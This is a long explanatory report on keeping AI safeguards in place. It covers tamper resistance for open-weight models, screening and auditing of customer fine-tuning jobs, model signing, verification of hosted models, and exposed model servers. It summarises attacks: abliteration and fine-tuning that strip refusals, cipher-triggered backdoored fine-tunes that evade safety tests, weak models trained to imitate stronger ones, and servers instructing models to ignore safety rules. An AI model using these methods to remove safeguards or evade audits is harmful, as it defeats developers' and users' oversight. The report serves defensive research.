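| Protection of a model with 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.15 million |
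| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20, and the advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about 20 short books, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. On medical exam questions, as opposed to medical text in general, the suppressed model was no better protected after the attack than the token-filtered one. The method is still interesting because it is simple and does little harm to general ability. It is unknown whether it works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

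### Training against simulated tampering

All these methods require a decision before training begins. A developer with a finished model has to suppress what the model already knows, and in 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed doing this by rehearsing the attack. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats two loops:

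1. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how useful the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The adjustment also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

Formally, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

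λ₁ × average of *L*ₜₐₘₚₑᵣ(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*ₖₑₑₚ(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average runs over several kinds of attack. The first loss, *L*ₜₐₘₚₑᵣ, is low when the attacked copy is useless to the attacker. The second, *L*ₖₑₑₚ, is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to that of the starting model. The two λs set the balance between these losses, and for weapons-related knowledge the researchers weighted the first four times as heavily as the second.

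Calculating exactly how a change in the original weights, θ, would alter the result of 64 training steps takes a lot of computation. TAR instead calculates which change to the attacked copy's weights would make that copy less useful, and applies the same change to θ.

The choice of *L*ₜₐₘₚₑᵣ mattered. When the researchers rewarded large errors in the attacked copy, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the copy recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, with the copy's predictions spread as evenly as possible over all tokens, worked better, and the defense eventually held for the whole simulated attack.

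In the published tests, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps on versions of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Afterwards, the TAR version averaged 31% on biosecurity questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The RMU version recovered to 58%, and the undefended model scored 70.5%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67% to 55%. It did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

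Two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR. Both used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of weights and takes less compute than training them all. The researchers expected a fix to be easy, but later tests found broader problems. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR, citing two outside studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

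### How long unlearning lasts

TAR is one of a family of methods called unlearning, which are meant to remove a subject from a finished model. RMU, for instance, trains the model so that text about the subject produces random internal activity, while it processes other text as before. Casper and colleagues report that in outside tests the best of these methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and many only dozens.

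*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier defences by running the same attack on each at several training speeds. The table gives the average number of steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, at whichever speed needed the fewest.

| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RMU | 23 |
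| Llama 3.1 8B with circuit breaking | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RepNoise | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | 66 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 126 |

At the slowest speed, the TAR model had reached only 31% when the test stopped after 510 steps. A designer who tried only that speed would have concluded that the defence worked, which helps to explain why published claims are so much better than outside results. Rosati helped to design RepNoise, so the low numbers are unlikely to come from a wish to make rivals look bad.

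Filtering lasted longest here too, but for only 126 steps rather than 10,000. The difference may come from the training material. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, from which a model has to pick up the relevant facts, whereas training on questions like those in the test raises the score more directly. The filtered model also isn't based on Llama, so some of its advantage over the others may not come from filtering.

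### Models that break when someone retrains them

Another group of defences is designed so that fine-tuning breaks the model, leaving the attacker with nothing useful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), describes and tests one such method, SEAM, which other researchers introduced in 2025.

SEAM uses the gradient, the list of directions in which changing each weight would increase the model's error. Fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM computes one gradient for harmful text (*h*) and one for ordinary text (*b*), and trains the model to minimise their similarity:

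similarity = (*h* · *b*) ÷ (length of *h* × length of *b*)

The similarity is lowest, at −1, when *h* and *b* point in exactly opposite directions. In an invented model with only two weights, where *h* is (3, 4) and *b* is (−4, −3), the similarity is −24 ÷ 25 = −0.96. If an attacker takes a step of size 0.01 to make this model better at harmful text, the error on harmful text falls by about 0.25, but the error on ordinary text rises by about 0.24. After enough such steps, the model is of little use.

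This trap works only if the attacker trains the model, and some ways around refusals involve no training. Kuo and colleagues tried one of these, abliteration, which removes the internal pattern that produces refusals, on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The figures are the share of harmful requests that succeeded in three test sets.

| Model | BeaverTails, before and after | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after |
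|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13%, 85% | 5%, 97% | 7%, 97% |
| SEAM | 2%, 73% | 0%, 96% | 1%, 93% |
| TAR | 5%, 26% | 4%, 62% | 29%, 33% |

SEAM barely helped, because the harmful knowledge was still in the weights and the attack never triggered the trap. TAR did better, but that result is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 77% for TAR on HarmBench instead of 33%. The "after" figures somewhat favor the attacker, because they count a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. However, ten well-chosen variants achieved about 85% as much success on average.

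Kuo and colleagues proposed abliteration-resistant tuning, which borrows TAR's idea of rehearsing the attack during training. It builds abliteration into the training objective so that the model learns to refuse even after the attack. Developers can add it to SEAM or TAR. It reduced the success rates of abliteration, controlling how the answer begins, and the two attacks combined by 10% to 20%. An attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time would still succeed in most cases, whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. The method is worth adding if its drawbacks are small, but it does not make a safeguard adequate if that safeguard leaves the knowledge in the model.

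Rosati and colleagues built a different kind of trap, SpecDef, which rewrites a finished model's weights without changing its answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answers as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 6. But if training adds 0.1 to the first number in each model, the first model's overall factor rises from 6 to 6.3, while the second's rises to 6.6. SpecDef increases this sensitivity until a normal training step overshoots and wrecks the model.

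At high enough strength, SpecDef made fine-tuning fail at every training speed tested, on language models with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. The defence itself changed the models' scores on general tests by at most about one percentage point. However, Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can restore normal training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, but not as security against a skilled attacker.

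### Can any safeguard survive someone who holds the weights?

On one view, tamper resistance can make an attack harder but cannot rule it out, because anyone who holds the weights can train them further. In the worst case, an attacker can teach the model a missing subject much as its developer would have done. No protection can therefore make an attack take more effort than building the ability from scratch, and the practical question is how much less an attack actually takes.

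The best-tested safeguard is the pretraining data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing it would cost less than $100. One full run of the original attack took about ten GPU-hours, or $50 at $5 per GPU-hour.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Increasing the size of the filtered models produced only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of the usual improvement for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even on the largest model.

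The opposing view is that missing knowledge is a different kind of barrier from a refusal. Abliteration and prompting can only bring out what the weights contain. To restore a missing subject, an attacker has to collect suitable data and know how to train a model on it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers lack this skill and that their $100 estimate assumes the attacker already has the data. In both studies, the researchers who simulated the attacks already had a well-organised collection of the relevant material. Someone without one would have to assemble it, and might need to understand the subject already to do that well. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is.

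Larger models also cost more to retrain. Restoring the protein models' ability to predict viral sequences took roughly 50 times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models. If the same number of tokens were enough, and computing costs rose in proportion to size, reversing a similar filter on Kimi K3 would cost about $20,000, which would stop many amateurs but not an organised group. This figure is a rough guess, and a model that uses only part of its weights for each token would be cheaper to retrain.

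The most direct challenge to the idea of a lasting barrier came in October, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argued in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. They constructed a simple mathematical model that contains no information about the forbidden task but still learns it in a single training step. How fast a model learns depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on the information it contains.

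They then tested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They changed the weights of some models so that the models gave the same answers but responded differently to training. The table shows scores after 293 steps.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 69% | 60% |
| Filtered | 59% | 45% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69% | 54% |
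| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 62% | 43% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up completely on the questions used in training. On new questions, the slowed unfiltered model did worse than the ordinary filtered one, even though it had trained on all the data. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance.

That conclusion goes further than the results. On new questions, which are a better test of knowledge, the faster filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one by six points. Each figure averages only three runs, some of which varied by more than six points, and the test was far shorter than the original one. The experiment does show that slow relearning under one attack is poor evidence that knowledge is missing, because a developer could produce the same slowness by rewriting the weights.

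The evidence suggests that tamper resistance only makes attacks more expensive. No published defence has forced a capable attacker to spend nearly as much as it cost to train the model. Filtering the training data still raises an attacker's costs more reliably than the alternatives. Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never learned, although an attacker can supply that knowledge in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects against people who only download a model and run a ready-made tool to remove its refusals. It protects much less once a better-equipped group has restored the knowledge and published the modified model.

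### What developers ship

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, reviewed eight leading AI companies in November 2025. It found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the open-weight models it listed, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek's R1, Zhipu's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

The institute evidently did not count data filtering, since OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss. Other developers have also mentioned filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no sign in public disclosures that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

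According to Maiwald and colleagues, Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes.

Most of the measures that open-weight developers have described in 2026 concern testing and release timing, such as Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling and Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3. These measures do not make a model harder to alter. Moonshot came closer by deliberately weakening Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, since an attacker would have to rebuild that skill, but the change is not known to have survived adversarial fine-tuning by outsiders.

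*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. It lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a problem for further research. One of its lead writers, Stephen Casper, also co-led *Deep Ignorance*, so the endorsement of filtering is not fully independent.

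Few developers would accept a loss of 12 percentage points in general knowledge, as with TAR, for a defence that outsiders can defeat in under 100 steps. They have less reason to leave out filtering, which takes little computing power and seems to reduce ability only slightly outside the filtered subject. The main difficulty is that a developer has to choose the filter before it knows how capable the model will be, and correcting a bad choice may mean training the model again from the start.

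## Screening requests to fine-tune closed models

A developer that keeps its weights private can still let customers fine-tune its model. The customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the altered copy as a service. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the training can weaken the model's refusals just as it does in a downloaded model.

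A developer that fine-tunes a closed model for customers has several defences that it would give up by releasing the weights. It knows something about the customer, sees the training data, controls the training and can test the result before anyone uses it. It can also refuse to run the training, whereas an open-weight model has to withstand whatever training an attacker chooses.

### What customers can fine-tune in late 2026

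OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, along with every model customers have fine-tuned from them. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement, so the closure may have nothing to do with security.

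Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list three tunable models in October 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite) and add Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the same two months but did not announce fine-tuning for any of them. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute found that customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model.

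Microsoft resells OpenAI's models. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini and some open-weight models. By June, Microsoft also offered GPT-5, but only by invitation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, listed its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in July. Most of these models are much less capable than their developers' best, which limits the harm a customer could do with a fine-tuned copy.

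### Who may apply and what data they may send

Providers can first control which customers are allowed to fine-tune. Microsoft's invitation list for GPT-5 keeps out anonymous customers and makes it harder for banned customers to return under a new name. It doesn't stop a dishonest employee at a respectable company, or a customer whose harmless data accidentally weakens the model's safeguards. Microsoft also lets a customer's ordinary users train a model, but only users with an owner role can deploy it. This helps a customer control its own staff, but a malicious customer can give itself the owner role.

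Next, the developer can check the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers older GPT-4 models, describes an automatic scan for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds such content above a set severity, the fine-tuning job fails before training starts. The scan catches crude attempts and some careless ones, but the four categories don't obviously cover advice on hacking.

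In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight malicious datasets through OpenAI's public moderation filter to measure how much a filter of this kind misses. It flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, malicious material made up 1% of the total and was hidden among ordinary conversations. The filter flagged some of the ordinary conversations, including a harmless reflection on death, but none of the malicious material.

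A customer reported in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI had rejected a training file even though the public filter had passed almost everything in it. The check on uploaded files may therefore be stricter than the filter that Egler and colleagues used.

Training data can weaken a model's safeguards even when every item in it looks harmless, so filtering items one at a time is not enough. Developers also need to test how the fine-tuned model behaves.

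### Limiting what training can change

The developer can also restrict the training itself, after checking the data and before running the final test. This defence suits closed models especially well, because someone with a downloaded model would leave the restriction out.

Microsoft and Google Cloud both offer parameter-efficient fine-tuning, mainly to save computing power. It is a weak safeguard, since the two attacks that defeated the TAR defence also used this method.

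*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposed a more targeted restriction. Because refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, the restriction limits how much fine-tuning changes the model's original predictions for those tokens.

A simplified version of the idea adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = −ln *p* + β × *D*

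Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the next token in the customer's example. *D* measures how far the model's prediction has moved from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty at that position in the answer. Suppose the original model would begin with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, and a malicious example begins with "Sure". Then

*D* = 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ (1 − *p*)) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ *p*)

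With no penalty, training would push the probability of "Sure" towards 100%. With a penalty of strength β, the loss is lowest when that probability is 91% if β is 0.1, 10% if β is 10, and 2% if β is 100. A developer could use a high β for the first few tokens and a low one afterwards, so that customers can still change most of each answer.

The penalty has to be strong to be useful. If each answer had a 10% chance of beginning with "Sure", a user who asked the same question ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one that did. But a strong penalty may hinder honest customers. A company that wants the model to sort emails into categories needs the first token to change, because that token is the category.

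One of the eight attacks that Egler and colleagues tested produces a model that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway. Protecting the first few tokens of a response does little against this attack, because the harmful change comes later.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects specific tokens instead of specific positions in an answer. It compares how much probability a safety-trained model and its base version give each token when answering harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences. It then limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's use of those tokens. This might protect a refusal wherever it occurs in an answer, but the list came from one pair of Qwen models with 7 billion parameters. A developer would need its own list, and should test it against attacks that don't target the listed tokens.

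### Testing the finished model

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes how OpenAI tests every fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and "illicit" advice. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the finished model and blocks it if it gives harmful answers too often. Microsoft also tests the partly trained model that a customer gets by pausing a job, so pausing doesn't avoid the check.

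These tests can catch accidental damage as well as deliberate attacks, because they don't depend on the customer's intentions. They can also be erratic. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum post, a customer said that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

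A bigger weakness is that a fixed list of questions reveals only the behaviour it triggers. A malicious customer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless they are written in a certain form, such as a private code. Egler and colleagues trained eight malicious models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and report that all of them evaded the existing defences.

### Auditing agents

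To find hidden changes of this kind, Egler and colleagues used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates each fine-tuning job as a human auditor might. It can see the customer's data and question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It chooses its own order of work, but an audit goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads individual training examples. It can also have another model summarise the whole dataset in batches of 100, so that a few bad examples are harder to hide.
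2. It forms a theory about what the data might teach the model to do.
3. It puts the same requests to both models, phrased to suit the theory, and compares their answers. Any difference must come from the fine-tuning or from chance.
4. It can run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, either as written or adapted to the theory, and write small programs to encode requests or decode answers.
5. It gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains the evidence.

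The researchers tested the agent on the eight malicious models and five harmless ones. The harmless models included difficult cases, such as one trained on Kashmiri text and one trained on educational examples of insecure code. With each set of tools, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that the agent flagged at thresholds that allowed different rates of false alarms.

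| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The adapted test made the largest difference. The agent reads the training data to learn what to look for, then uses the test to check whether the model does it. In one case the agent worked out a cipher from a few training examples, wrote a harmful request in it, and got a harmful answer that the original model would not have given.

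The headline result, 56.2% detection with 1% false alarms, is fragile because 1% of the 100 harmless audits is a single audit. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to exclude that audit, detection with all tools fell to 6.2%. The agent without the summaries and the programming tool still detected 45.3%, so it is the safer choice on this evidence. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The true rate is even less certain here because the audits covered only five models and so were not independent.

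Some of the false alarms were partly right. The Kashmiri model did sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. If an innocent customer's fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards, the provider should repair the model, for example with extra training on refusals, rather than accuse the customer. A persistent agent can also get a normal model to misbehave and then wrongly attribute the misbehavior to fine-tuning.

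Running several audits of the same job improves detection. In another version, ten agents each audited the job, using only the training data and queries to both models, and an eleventh read their reports and investigated further. This setup detected 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

A basic audit cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would add perhaps 10% to the price, which seems reasonable for a powerful model. Detection also depends on the agent's ability, so a model from late 2026 would probably detect more than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Attackers may adapt by sending data that the agent can't understand or that distracts it. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

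### Why most alerts would be false

Even a much better detector would mostly flag innocent customers, because few customers are malicious. Suppose that Alder, the invented developer, receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs in a year and 10 of them are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alerts: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

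Only 9 of about 109 alerts, or 8%, are real. If Alder blocked every flagged customer, it would turn away 11 honest ones for each attacker it stopped. With the 56.2% detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured, fewer than 6 alerts would be real and about 100 would still be false.

The detector is still useful because it reduces 10,000 jobs to 109, few enough for people to examine. At two hours each, the reviews would take one employee about six weeks. Alder should treat an alert as a reason to look closer, and in the meantime could delay the model or ask the customer what it is for.

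Alder could also try to reduce false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector was that good, Alder would need to test it on more than 3,000 harmless jobs with no false alarms. A developer with a busy fine-tuning service has that many jobs to test on, but academic researchers usually don't.

Running a second, different test on the flagged jobs would be an easier improvement. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, about 8 of the 10 attacks and only 1 harmless job would fail both. The errors of real tests would overlap more, since a harmless job that has weakened the model's refusals may well fail both.

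Missed attacks are also a problem, because a rejected attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 56.2% chance of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three goes undetected is about 82%. Checks on who may apply make the later tests more effective if the developer bans the attackers it catches and can recognise them when they return.

### Monitoring in use

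After release, the developer can still monitor how customers use a fine-tuned model. This is the only control that lets the developer respond to actual misuse, including misuse of a model that passed every earlier test. Google's general monitoring of its AI services is an example. According to Google Cloud, automated classifiers look for abuse, and Google may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days to investigate them. For at least some models, Google's staff may also read flagged prompts, but customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

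Since 11 November 2026, companies that build products on Gemini have been able to tag each request with an anonymous identifier for the user who made it. Google can then act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole company. Google relies on the company to supply accurate identifiers, so the system helps honest resellers more than it constrains dishonest ones.

Monitoring that judges only the text has the same weakness as data filters. A classifier that does not flag coded training examples would probably not flag a conversation in the same code, though Egler and colleagues did not test this. An auditing agent could help by giving the monitor a list of suspicious patterns from the fine-tuning job to look for. If the monitor does detect abuse, the developer can switch the model off.

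## Checking models and hosts after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies store them, compress them and run them for customers. People who rely on these companies may want to check that a file is the one the developer published, that a host runs the model it advertises, and that the host can keep intruders out.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals any change to a file, but only to someone who knows the correct hash. An intruder who controls a download page can replace the model and post the new file's hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, the intruder cannot sign the replacement in the developer's name.

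A model usually comes as a collection of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a common format for signing such collections in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The developer's software lists every file in the collection with its hash.
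2. It signs the whole list once and stores the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's software checks the signature, recomputes the hash of each file and compares it with the list.

Because the signature covers the whole list, the check fails if someone combines the genuine weights with an altered tokenizer.

NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. It is less clear whether Google has added signing to its model platform, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), published that July, describes signing as already integrated there, but six days later Pearcy (2025) wrote in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that Google was still prototyping it.

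Users also have to check who signed the model. The format accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, which an impostor can make as easily as a real developer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-issued certificates. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) reports on a fake repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. A signature would have protected only users who checked that it was OpenAI's.

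A valid signature shows that a model hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it is safe. Someone who removes a model's safeguards can sign the result, and the signature will be valid. Pearcy cites the SolarWinds attack, in which malicious software went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature. He recommends also scanning models for malicious code. His company, HiddenLayer, sells a scanner, but the advice is sound because the two checks detect different things.

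Neither check catches every problem. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that examining only the model file can miss harm from poisoned training data and ignores the software that runs the model.

### Compressed copies

To fit a model on an ordinary computer, many people download a version that a third party has compressed and never run the files the developer signed. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of publicly reachable model servers, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the compression formats observed.

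Whoever compressed the model can sign the new file, but that signature doesn't show that the file came from the developer's weights. The best proof would be to compress the original again and get exactly the same file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the compression exactly. For comparison, independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96% of the software packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system.

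Liu and Tsai could trace both the original weights and any other data used in the compression for 148 of the 198. The missing information was about the computer and software settings, which matter because of rounding. A 4-bit format stores each weight as a small whole number and gives each group of weights a shared scale. With a scale of 0.11, for example, a weight of 0.34 is stored as 3, which the software later converts back to 0.33. The compression software searches for the best scale, and small rounding differences can change the result. If the scale is 0.1100 on one machine and 0.1101 on another, the two models will behave almost identically, but their hashes will differ.

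Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that had published more details than most. The published details alone were not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. When the researchers supplied the missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers and servers. The score of zero out of 198 is therefore due more to poor records than to any technical barrier. GGUF has no field for recording the computing environment.

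A verifier could instead accept small differences, but this would let a dishonest publisher hide changes. Liu and Tsai estimate that random changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as honest variation, and their statistics did not detect a carefully targeted change. Removing the variation would be better. One compiler setting produced identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%. Publishers have little reason not to use it, since the loss of quality is so small.

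Even an exact match has limits. If the original model was malicious, compressing it honestly will reproduce the problem.

### Comparing a host's answers with a trusted copy

Customers who use a model through a hosting company never see its weights, so the company could save money by serving a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the same name. For an open-weight model, an outsider can check by running a trusted copy and comparing its answers with the host's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls this a model equality test.

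Even if a host runs the same model as the examiner's trusted copy, their answers won't match word for word, because models choose words partly at random. A rank-based test allows for this. For each question, the examiner might generate 99 answers with the trusted copy, then rank those and the host's answer by how likely the trusted copy was to write each one. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Over 200 questions, about 20 of the host's answers should fall in the least likely tenth. If 45 do, that is nearly six standard deviations above the expected number, so the host is almost certainly running something different.

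Honest hosts of the same model can give different answers because they use different processors, software and temperature settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to ignore such differences. It adjusts for temperature, counts the answers that remain unusually unlikely, and compares the count with those from a range of honest setups. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services examined, which offered models from two families. It could also detect a host that substituted another model for only 10% of its answers. This took a few hundred requests, which cost less than a dollar, and a few minutes on a GPU.

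At that price, a customer could repeat the test every week. However, the evidence comes from only two families of models, and a host that adds its own instructions to every request may be harder to judge fairly. A test for removed safeguards should also include requests that the original model refuses, because the altered copy may answer ordinary questions just as the original does.

### Hosts that imitate another model

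A host that expects a test can prepare for it. Zhang, Li and Wang (June 2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a host can cheaply fine-tune a weak model to pass as a stronger one in some tests. They used three pairs of models, each a weaker and a stronger model from the same family. The table shows how often each model passed as the stronger one.

| Type of test | Weak model, unaltered | Weak model, imitating | Genuine strong model |
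|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen to reveal a model's identity | 4% to 12% | 76% to 95% | 81% to 92% |
| Classifier trained on ordinary conversations | 7% to 29% | 59% to 71% | 77% to 99% |
| Statistical comparison of answers | 7% to 43% | 23% to 60% | 97% to 100% |

Tests that use a few special questions were the easiest to fool. The statistical comparison was the hardest, but in one pair the imitator still passed 60% of the time. Imitators passed two of the tests much less often when the model they imitated was from a different family, at most 6% of the time on the identity questions and 33% on the statistical comparison. Imitators fooled the conversation classifier more than 95% of the time.

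The largest model that Zhang, Li and Wang imitated had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well this would work with the best current models. They also did not test the two newer methods, which may be harder to fool.

Imitation did not make the weak models more capable, so customers can use capability tests to detect imitators. On a test of school mathematics, one imitator scored 9% while the model it imitated scored 50%, a gap that a few dozen fresh questions would reveal. Another imitator scored 78%, against 86% for the model it imitated, and detecting that gap would take several hundred questions.

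This trick matters less to developers looking for leaked models, because a thief wants the model to go unrecognized. It matters most to customers who are paying for a better model than they get. A host could give them stronger evidence with attestation that covers the weights as well as the software.

### Model servers open to the internet

Many people run open-weight models on their own machines with a program called Ollama. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to count the servers people had opened this way.

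Over 293 days, their scans found 175,108 of these servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China. The number open at any one time was much smaller, since 36% of the servers appeared in only one observation. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. TechInformed mentions a 2025 Cisco study that found just over 1,100, but the two studies used different methods, so the difference between their figures is only weak evidence of growth.

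Most of these servers run models that anyone can download, so theft of the weights is a minor concern. The larger risk is that strangers can use the servers without an account, a bill or any monitoring. A criminal could use one to write thousands of fraudulent emails, and the owner would pay for the electricity. About 48% of the servers also advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An intruder might be able to use such a model to reach the owner's private files.

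At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, gave their models standard instructions to ignore safety rules. SentinelLABS treats this count as a minimum because the scans could read only instructions that the servers revealed. The count also excludes models whose safeguards someone had removed from the weights.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

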